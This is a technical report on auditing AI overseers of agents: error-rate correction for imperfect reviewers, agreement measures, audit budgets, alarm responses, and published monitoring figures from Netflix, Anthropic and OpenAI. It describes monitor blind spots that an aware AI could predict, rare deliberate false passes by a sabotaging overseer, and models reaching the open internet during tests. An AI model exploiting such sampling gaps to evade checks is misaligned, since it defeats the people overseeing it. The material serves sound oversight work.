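Suppose 1% of an AI overseer's verdicts are bad, and human labelers flag 80% of the bad verdicts but also 2% of the correct ones (a specificity of 98%). The measured error rate is then 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate, and 71% of the alleged errors are false, because correct verdicts outnumber bad ones by 99 to one. If only 0.1% of verdicts are bad, 96% of the alleged errors are false.

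False objections also slow the detection of a change. In the earlier CUSUM example, the share of false passes rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, and perfect reviewers needed about 4.5 weeks to notice. With these less reliable reviewers, the apparent share rose only from 2.1% to 2.4%, and detection would take about 80 weeks by the same first-order formula.

### Recovering the true rate

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which an earlier section used to correct for an AI's errors, can also correct for the reviewers' errors. Write p for the true error rate and a for the apparent one. As Chen and colleagues show for AI judges, the formula comes from writing a as the sum of recognised errors and false objections:

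a = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p) = (s + c − 1) × p + (1 − c)

Solving for p gives

p = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 1%

The correction gives the true rate on average, but the estimate is less precise than it would be with perfect reviewers. With 500 audits, the margin of error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for perfect reviewers. Reducing it to 0.9 would take about 4.5 times as many labels.

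Even this margin is right only if the team knows s and c exactly. If the team assumes a specificity of 98% but the true figure is 97%, the corrected rate is 2.3% instead of 1%. If the true figure is 99%, the corrected rate is negative. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If the team assumes 80% but the true figure is 70%, the formula still gives 0.9%.

To estimate s and c, the team can mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work. As with AI scanners, about 100 known bad verdicts are enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity. Specificity is harder to estimate precisely enough. If reviewers wrongly object to ten of 500 correct verdicts, the exact confidence interval for the rate of false objections is 1.0% to 3.6%. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from below zero to 2.3%, even if the team knew the apparent rate exactly.

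Published corrections often rely on small samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, some of which compared two human reviewers, though the test set had no pairs of that kind. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity on a set of film recommendations depended on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 calibration cases for each of two conditions, and its corrected difference between them could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

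The correction doesn't help if the checker never flags a defect, because the formula gives zero or less when the apparent defect rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no defects in conversations where people confirmed 23.

### Mistakes and legitimate disagreement

The correction assumes that every case has a correct label. A reviewer who overlooks a line in a log has made a mistake, but two careful reviewers can also read the same rule differently. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", one reviewer may think this permits deleting shared copies and another may not. Until the organisation decides what the rule means, nobody can say which reviewer has the higher sensitivity.

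When human labels can be wrong, the choice of annotator can change the result more than the correction does. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used an AI model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose and corrected the model's counts with human labels. The corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% using one annotator's labels and 24.0% using the other's.

Extra labels help catch mistakes, because independent reviewers rarely overlook the same line, but when reviewers genuinely disagree, they only measure how divided the reviewers are. A team can often tell the two apart by showing reviewers each other's reasons. Someone who missed a fact will usually change the label, but if both reviewers stand by their answers, the rule probably needs clarifying. Until it is clarified, the team should count such cases separately from bad verdicts.

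### Agreement beyond chance

Without an answer key, researchers usually judge the quality of human labels by how often people agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The overseer in the running example agrees with correct labels on 99.7% of cases. Because both nearly always say "pass", chance alone would produce agreement on 96.2%:

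0.02 × 0.019 + 0.98 × 0.981 = 0.962

Kappa is therefore 0.92. For an overseer that passed everything, agreement would be exactly what chance produces, so kappa would be zero.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives a common scale on which a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. But kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If two reviewers each flag 80% of violations and 2% of harmless cases, and their mistakes are independent, their kappa is 0.63 when half of the cases are violations but only 0.34 when 1.9% are. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) avoided this drop by checking 50 cases that its AI judge had passed and 50 that it had failed. The resulting kappa of 0.82 can't be compared with one from a random sample of an overseer's verdicts.

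Reviewers' mistakes also limit what a comparison with the overseer can show. If each reviewer is right on 95% of cases, a perfect overseer agrees with a reviewer 95% of the time. An overseer that gets 1% of verdicts wrong agrees 94.1% of the time, so the comparison barely separates the two. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent agree with each other on only 90.5% of cases, so an AI can agree with people more than they agree with each other. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports an example, with kappa of 0.71 and 0.81 between a panel of AI judges and two people, and 0.68 between the two people.

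*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, checked its AI judge against six people, with two people labelling each of 90 chatbot replies. The two people agreed with each other on 88.9% of replies (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with them in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71). The judge seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, but the sample is small, and the Wilson interval for agreement between people (80 of 90 replies) runs from 81% to 94%.

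A second study of 180 replies found a somewhat larger gap, 86.7% compared with 82.2%, and traced it to flattery. On that topic, people agreed with each other on 90% of replies, but the judge agreed with them in only 70% of comparisons. These figures are rough because there were only 20 replies per topic, but they suggest that the judge had trouble with flattery and the people did not. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), by contrast, kappa was 0.52 between the AI judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. Both figures are low, so the distinction was probably hard to draw.

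### Can AI judges supply the missing labels?

An organisation short of reviewers may want another AI to provide some of the trusted labels. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether this is justified. For each case, the test draws three human labels, replaces one with the AI's label and measures how agreement changes. It repeats this on many resampled sets of cases. The AI passes if agreement falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement in at least 95% of the repetitions. If human agreement is 0.70 on a scale similar to kappa, disagreement is 0.30, so agreement with the AI included must stay above 0.67.

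With a standard prompt, AI models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. About 100 cases were often enough to reach a decision. On one image dataset with known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass means only that the AI is an acceptable substitute for a typical member of that group of reviewers. If people hardly agree, even random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect errors that the AI shares with people. For an overseer, 100 random cases would contain only about two violations, so the team would have to add violations or use far more cases, each with at least three human labels.

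Using many AI judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models answer 1,000 questions in each of three language tasks. A hundred people had already labelled every question. The 32 AI votes matched the spread of human answers only as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels would, depending on the task. Li, Yu and Li estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most about four human labels.

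They also counted errors against the most common human answer. By that measure, the 32 models were worth about two independent votes, because they tended to be wrong on the same questions. The formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The same reasoning applies to people. Three reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they learned from the same flawed guidelines, are worth 1.5 independent reviewers.

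### Hiding the verdict and allowing more time

Hiding the overseer's verdict from reviewers protects sensitivity. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example can see the verdict and accept it without checking half the time. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, and false objections fall from 2% to 1%. The apparent error rate is now 1.4%, closer to the true 1% than before, but reviewers find only half as many real errors.

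Experiments confirm that people defer to labels they can see. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' labels matched an AI's 44% of the time when the experts worked alone and 72% when they saw its suggestions. In a larger experiment, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations, and those who saw AI suggestions often adopted them. The AI's measured performance rose when the researchers used these labels as the standard.

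The suggestions didn't save time. In the main dataset, people took 66 to 91 seconds per item with suggestions and 54 without, though those with suggestions also had an extra question to answer. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found the opposite in a small trial with two annotators, who took about 50% longer when they could not see the AI's labels. Hiding the AI's verdict could be worthwhile even if it slows reviewers that much. The team could do only 333 audits in the time that 500 take with the verdict visible, but if hiding it raised sensitivity from 40% to 80%, reviewers would still find a third more errors.

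More time per case may also improve labels, but it doesn't guarantee accurate ones. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with 90 minutes per case barely separated sabotaged from honest research. Their AUROC was 0.59, meaning they rated a random sabotaged case as more suspicious than a random honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

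### More audits or better audits

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between checking more cases and checking each one more carefully. Detection depends only on the product rs, where r is the share of cases checked and s is the share of bad verdicts that reviewers recognise when they check them. Doubling the time per case halves r, so it improves detection only if s more than doubles. That is impossible if reviewers already recognise at least half of the bad verdicts they check.

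Measurement is different because false objections matter so much. The table uses the earlier figures (1% bad verdicts, sensitivity 80%, specificity 98%) and assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent. Each plan takes as much time as 500 ordinary labels. With two reviewers, a verdict counts as an error only if both object to it.

| Plan | Cases audited | Alleged errors | Real errors among them | Margin after correction |
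|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per case | 500 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.8 points |
| One reviewer with twice the time, half as many mistakes | 250 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 points |
| Two reviewers on every case | 250 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 points |
| Second reviewer only for alleged errors | 486 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 points |

Sending only the alleged errors to a second reviewer is clearly the best of these plans. It takes about 14 labels and removes nearly all the false objections. (The margins are for planning; with so few errors, a report of one week's result needs an exact method.)

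Annotation studies have reached mixed conclusions about whether to label each item more than once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) got more stable rankings from one rating per document than from two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found it better to spread labels over more items at all 15 budgets it tested. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons between two AI models more reproducible. Label reliability may explain part of the difference. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained image classifiers on deliberately corrupted labels and found that relabelling became more valuable as the labels got worse. None of these studies looked at rare errors, where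 a team can relabel only the few cases in which the first reviewer objected.

The second reviewer should receive those cases mixed with ordinary ones and not be told that anyone objected. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's false objections, about five survive each week instead of almost none. When the two reviewers disagree, someone has to decide who is right, preferably on evidence rather than seniority. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), a study of whether AI models follow earlier instructions, settled some disagreements by checking whether a withdrawn definition was still present in the output. It also kept both original labels, so others can see how often the reviewers differed.

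Rechecking only alleged errors favours the overseer, because the second review can clear it of errors but can't find ones the first reviewer missed. In the example, the uncorrected error rate after the second review is 0.7%, below the true 1%. To measure how much reviewers miss, the team also has to recheck some cases where the first reviewer agreed with the overseer, or include verdicts it already knows are wrong.

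## How can the number of checks per week be chosen?

More checks cost more, but they reveal an overseer's mistakes sooner. An organisation that can estimate both the cost of checking and the cost of mistakes going unnoticed for longer can calculate the weekly number of checks with the lowest total cost.

### Label costs and the cost of delay

Let a be the number of audits a week and c the cost of one label. Suppose the overseer gets worse λ times a week on average, each week in which nobody notices does H dollars of harm, and an alarm takes m audits after the change. At a audits a week, the alarm takes m/a weeks. The average weekly cost is

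cost = c × a + λ × H × m / a

The first term rises with the number of audits and the second falls. The total is lowest when one more audit adds as much to the first as it takes off the second, so c = λ × H × m / a². Solving for a gives

a = √(λ × H × m / c)

Take two changes a year (λ = 2/52), harm of $50,000 a week and $20 a label. For m, take the 344 audits calculated earlier for a rise in errors from 2% to 6%. Then

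a = √(0.0385 × 50,000 × 344 / 20) ≈ 182 audits a week

The labels then cost about $3,640 a week, undetected errors cost the same on average, and the alarm comes about 1.9 weeks after a change. These figures are illustrative, and an organisation would have to replace them all with its own.

The best number of audits grows with the square root of the harm, so quadrupling the harm to $200,000 a week only doubles the number of audits, to 364. Rough guesses are therefore good enough. An organisation that carries out half or twice the best number pays only 25% more than the minimum. With the other figures unchanged, the harm would have to be about $378,000 a week to justify all 500 audits in the running example.

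The best number of audits also depends on the size of the change that the organisation wants to detect. For a rise in false passes from 0.1% to 0.5%, m is 2,270, and the formula gives 467 audits a week if the harm is still $50,000. False alarms make little difference. If each one costs $20,000 to investigate and they occur once per 10,000 audits, they add $2 to the cost of an audit, and the best number falls from 182 to 173.

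### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that harm builds up week by week until the alarm. That is reasonable for careless reviews of routine code, but not for irreversible harm. If a false pass lets an agent delete the only copy of a customer's records, all the damage happens at once, and an alarm two weeks later does not reduce it. A company also cannot average a loss that would bankrupt it against years without such a loss.

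The rate of change, λ, is usually a guess, because a team can count only the changes it noticed. If it noticed none, its estimate of λ is zero and the formula gives zero audits, and without audits the team would never notice a change. The rule of three is more cautious. After a year without a change, it treats up to three a year as still plausible, and the formula then gives 223 audits a week. This works only if the team would have noticed a change during that year.

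The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that went unnoticed for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged traffic. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's account, Anthropic later had another model search the stored transcripts. Leaving aside deliberate tests, Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62 transcripts that the model flagged.

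Auditing more of the classifiers' verdicts would not have revealed this failure, because the contractor exchanges had no verdicts to sample. To catch such a failure, auditors have to sample from an independent list of all traffic. They would then have noticed the missing verdict at the first contractor exchange they drew.

The formula fails in a different way when there is sabotage. If a saboteur gives only one bad verdict a week, random audits will almost certainly miss it, so no value of m is useful.

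An organisation in any of these situations can start from a required detection probability instead of a price. It decides the smallest fault it needs to detect, how soon it needs to detect it, and with what probability. For example, if it wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one false pass within four weeks when 0.2% of passes are false, the share formula gives 1,497 audits, or 375 a week. This method suits errors that should never happen. If even one such error would be intolerable, a human has to approve every action of that kind instead of checking a sample.

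### A plan for 500 labels

The plan below is for the overseer in the running example, which is wrong in 0.1% of its passes and 10% of its flags. The delays assume correct labels and one false alarm per 10,000 audits.

| Use | Labels a week | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passes | 365 | A rise in false passes to 1% in about two weeks, or to 0.5% in about six | A handful of bad passes |
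| Random flags | 70 | A rise in false flags to 20% in about three weeks | Anything the overseer missed |
| Second opinions on alleged errors | 15 | False objections by the first reviewer | Errors the first reviewer missed |
| New anchors and planted violations | 50 | A sudden change in the overseer, often within a day | New behaviour by the agents, or violations nobody thought of |

The split between passes and flags follows Neyman allocation, which gives more labels to the group that contributes more to the uncertainty. Reviewers see one pass in 268 and one flag in 29, so an estimate of total errors has to count each error found among the passes as 268 and each one found among the flags as 29. One week's estimate of the overall error rate has a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.3% rate itself. Over 13 weeks the margin shrinks to about 0.1 points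 if the overseer doesn't change. The organisation should therefore update its alarm with every label but report an error rate only once a quarter.

With the imperfect reviewers of the previous section (80% sensitivity, 98% specificity), the plan takes about 13 weeks instead of six to detect a rise in false passes to 0.5%. Without second opinions, which use only 15 labels, it would take more than 100 weeks.

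In the first four weeks, the team can use the last 50 labels each week to build a set of 200 anchors. Half of them should be violations that people wrote for this set. Writing a violation takes longer than labelling a case, so the start may be slower. The overseer can then judge all 200 anchors every day. After that, the team might spend 20 labels a week on new anchors and plants, which would renew the set every ten weeks. The other 30 could go to old anchors that reviewers label again without knowing it, to check whether the reviewers' standards have changed.

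The whole plan has only a 1 in 268 chance of catching a single deliberate false pass, so human approval of irreversible actions should have a separate budget if possible. If reviewers had to use 300 of the 500 weekly labels to approve irreversible commands, and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, only 146 would go to random passes. The rise to 0.5% would then take about 16 weeks to detect, even with perfect labels. In that case, it may be better to forbid the agents to issue irreversible commands.

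### What an alarm should trigger

The first step after an alarm is to find out whether it is real. Second reviewers can check the errors behind it within hours, and the overseer can judge the anchors again the same day, and neither step needs many labels.

After an alarm, the team has to audit a fresh sample, because the labels that raised the alarm may have done so by chance. This is slow for rare errors. Suppose the team audits another 1,000 passes to find out whether the share of false passes has risen from 0.1% to 0.5%. The sample has an 88% chance of containing three or more false passes if the share has risen to 0.5%, and an 8% chance if it is still 0.1%. Auditing these passes uses the entire budget for two weeks. Where errors are serious, the organisation should restrict the overseer while it waits for the result.

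If the alarm is real, the overseer's verdicts since the change began are suspect too. The last time the CUSUM score was zero is an estimate of when that was. If the share of false passes rises to 0.5% and the alarm takes six weeks, the overseer will have issued about 600,000 passes since the change, roughly 3,000 of them false. People cannot read them all, and the overseer would probably repeat its mistakes, so a different AI judge has to check them first. If that judge catches half of the false passes and wrongly flags 1% of the others, people will have about 7,600 cases to review, or 15 weeks of the budget. They should start with cases where the harm can still be undone, such as unreleased code.

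Anthropic carried out a much larger search after some of its models reached the open internet during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that a two-stage sweep flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, for closer review. That was still far more than people could read, and Anthropic used its own models to help work out what had happened.

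Suspending the overseer is the right response when people confirm a bad verdict that looks deliberate, or when the overseer guards actions that nobody can reverse. People who label 500 verdicts a week cannot take over all 100,000, so the organisation also has to return to an earlier version, switch to another model or stop the agents. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues keep the AI judge's previous instructions so that they can go back to them, and a person has to approve any retuned version before it goes live. Returning to an earlier version helps only if the overseer changed, because if the agents changed instead, the earlier version will probably make the same mistakes.

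Stopping the agents is the most disruptive choice, but the organisation can restart them in stages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a pause in training unreleased models. The company stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a new classifier to monitor them. It then resumed most of the training but kept some high-risk environments closed until people could review them.

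### Published practice

Netflix's system, which Kong and colleagues described in August 2026, is the clearest published example of a regular weekly check. People label about 300 texts a week out of hundreds of thousands. The sample contains fixed proportions of texts that the judge accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected for good, so results can be compared from week to week. At least three people rate each text, which makes 900 or more ratings a week, and the majority rating becomes the trusted label.

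Kong and colleagues then score the judge and each human rater against the majority on several measures, including the share of bad texts that each one rejects. An alarm goes off if

judge's score < average human score − 2 × standard deviation of the human scores

If three raters reject 90%, 94% and 98% of the bad texts, the average is 94% and the standard deviation is four points, so the judge has to reject at least 86%, which is two standard deviations below the average. The same rule applies separately to newly added titles. In a week of difficult texts, people disagree more, which lowers the minimum, so the judge isn't penalized for cases that people also find hard.

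But careless raters also disagree more, so the rule is most lenient when the human labels are worst. With only three raters, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so the limit will move from week to week by chance. There is also a smaller bias against the judge, because each rater is scored against a majority that includes the rater's own vote.

The weekly ratings also revealed problems that the alarm rule would have missed. Some texts compared stand-up specials that shared a genre label but came from very different cultures, and others met every criterion but were confusing to read. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines. A cost formula based only on detection delay leaves out this benefit of the checks.

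Research teams usually check an AI judge once and then rely on it. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) tested whether 16 language models would refuse to help with scientific misconduct, and used two AI judges to classify the 21,600 answers. Three people independently labelled a stratified sample of 1,000 answers (4.6%). The judges' kappas against the human consensus were 0.857 and 0.868, about the same as those between pairs of people (0.852 to 0.894). This is good evidence about the judges at the time of the study, but it required 3,000 labels, which is six weeks of the budget in the running example. The models refused about half of the requests for misconduct, so these kappas aren't comparable with the kappa for an overseer that flags 2% of cases.

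AI companies publish some figures on how much of their monitors' output people read. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an AI supervisor for its employees' coding agents that produced about 10,000 alerts a week. After an automatic filter removed common false alarms, a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts a week. By August, the number of transcripts read had risen to about 50 a week, according to the company's next risk report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that roughly 100,000 transcripts a week were being flagged by then. Human reading therefore seems to have grown much more slowly than the number of flags, although Anthropic changed its monitors in between. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that about 1,000 conversations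 at OpenAI were sent for human review in roughly five months, or about 46 a week. Many of them came from staff deliberately testing the monitor.

All of these figures count cases that a monitor had flagged. None measures how often people check a random sample of what the monitors passed, and Anthropic's February description of its monitoring doesn't give that rate either. Anthropic instead tested the supervisor on known violations. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic violations and all five that staff had made by editing real records, though five out of five is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 48%. The test left out the filter, which can also discard real violations. thezvi reports that in tests of the August system, the filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but twice removed most of the true ones.

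The August report gives exact sampling rates for AI monitors checking agents, but not for people checking the monitors. One monitor checks 25% of the potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use and, less consistently, 0.02% of all traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor has about a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten harmful transcripts, unless another monitor flags them first.

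Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring leaves out some agent activity in ways a sufficiently aware AI could predict. thezvi objects that purely random monitoring could avoid this by giving every output, however harmless it seems, a small chance of being checked.
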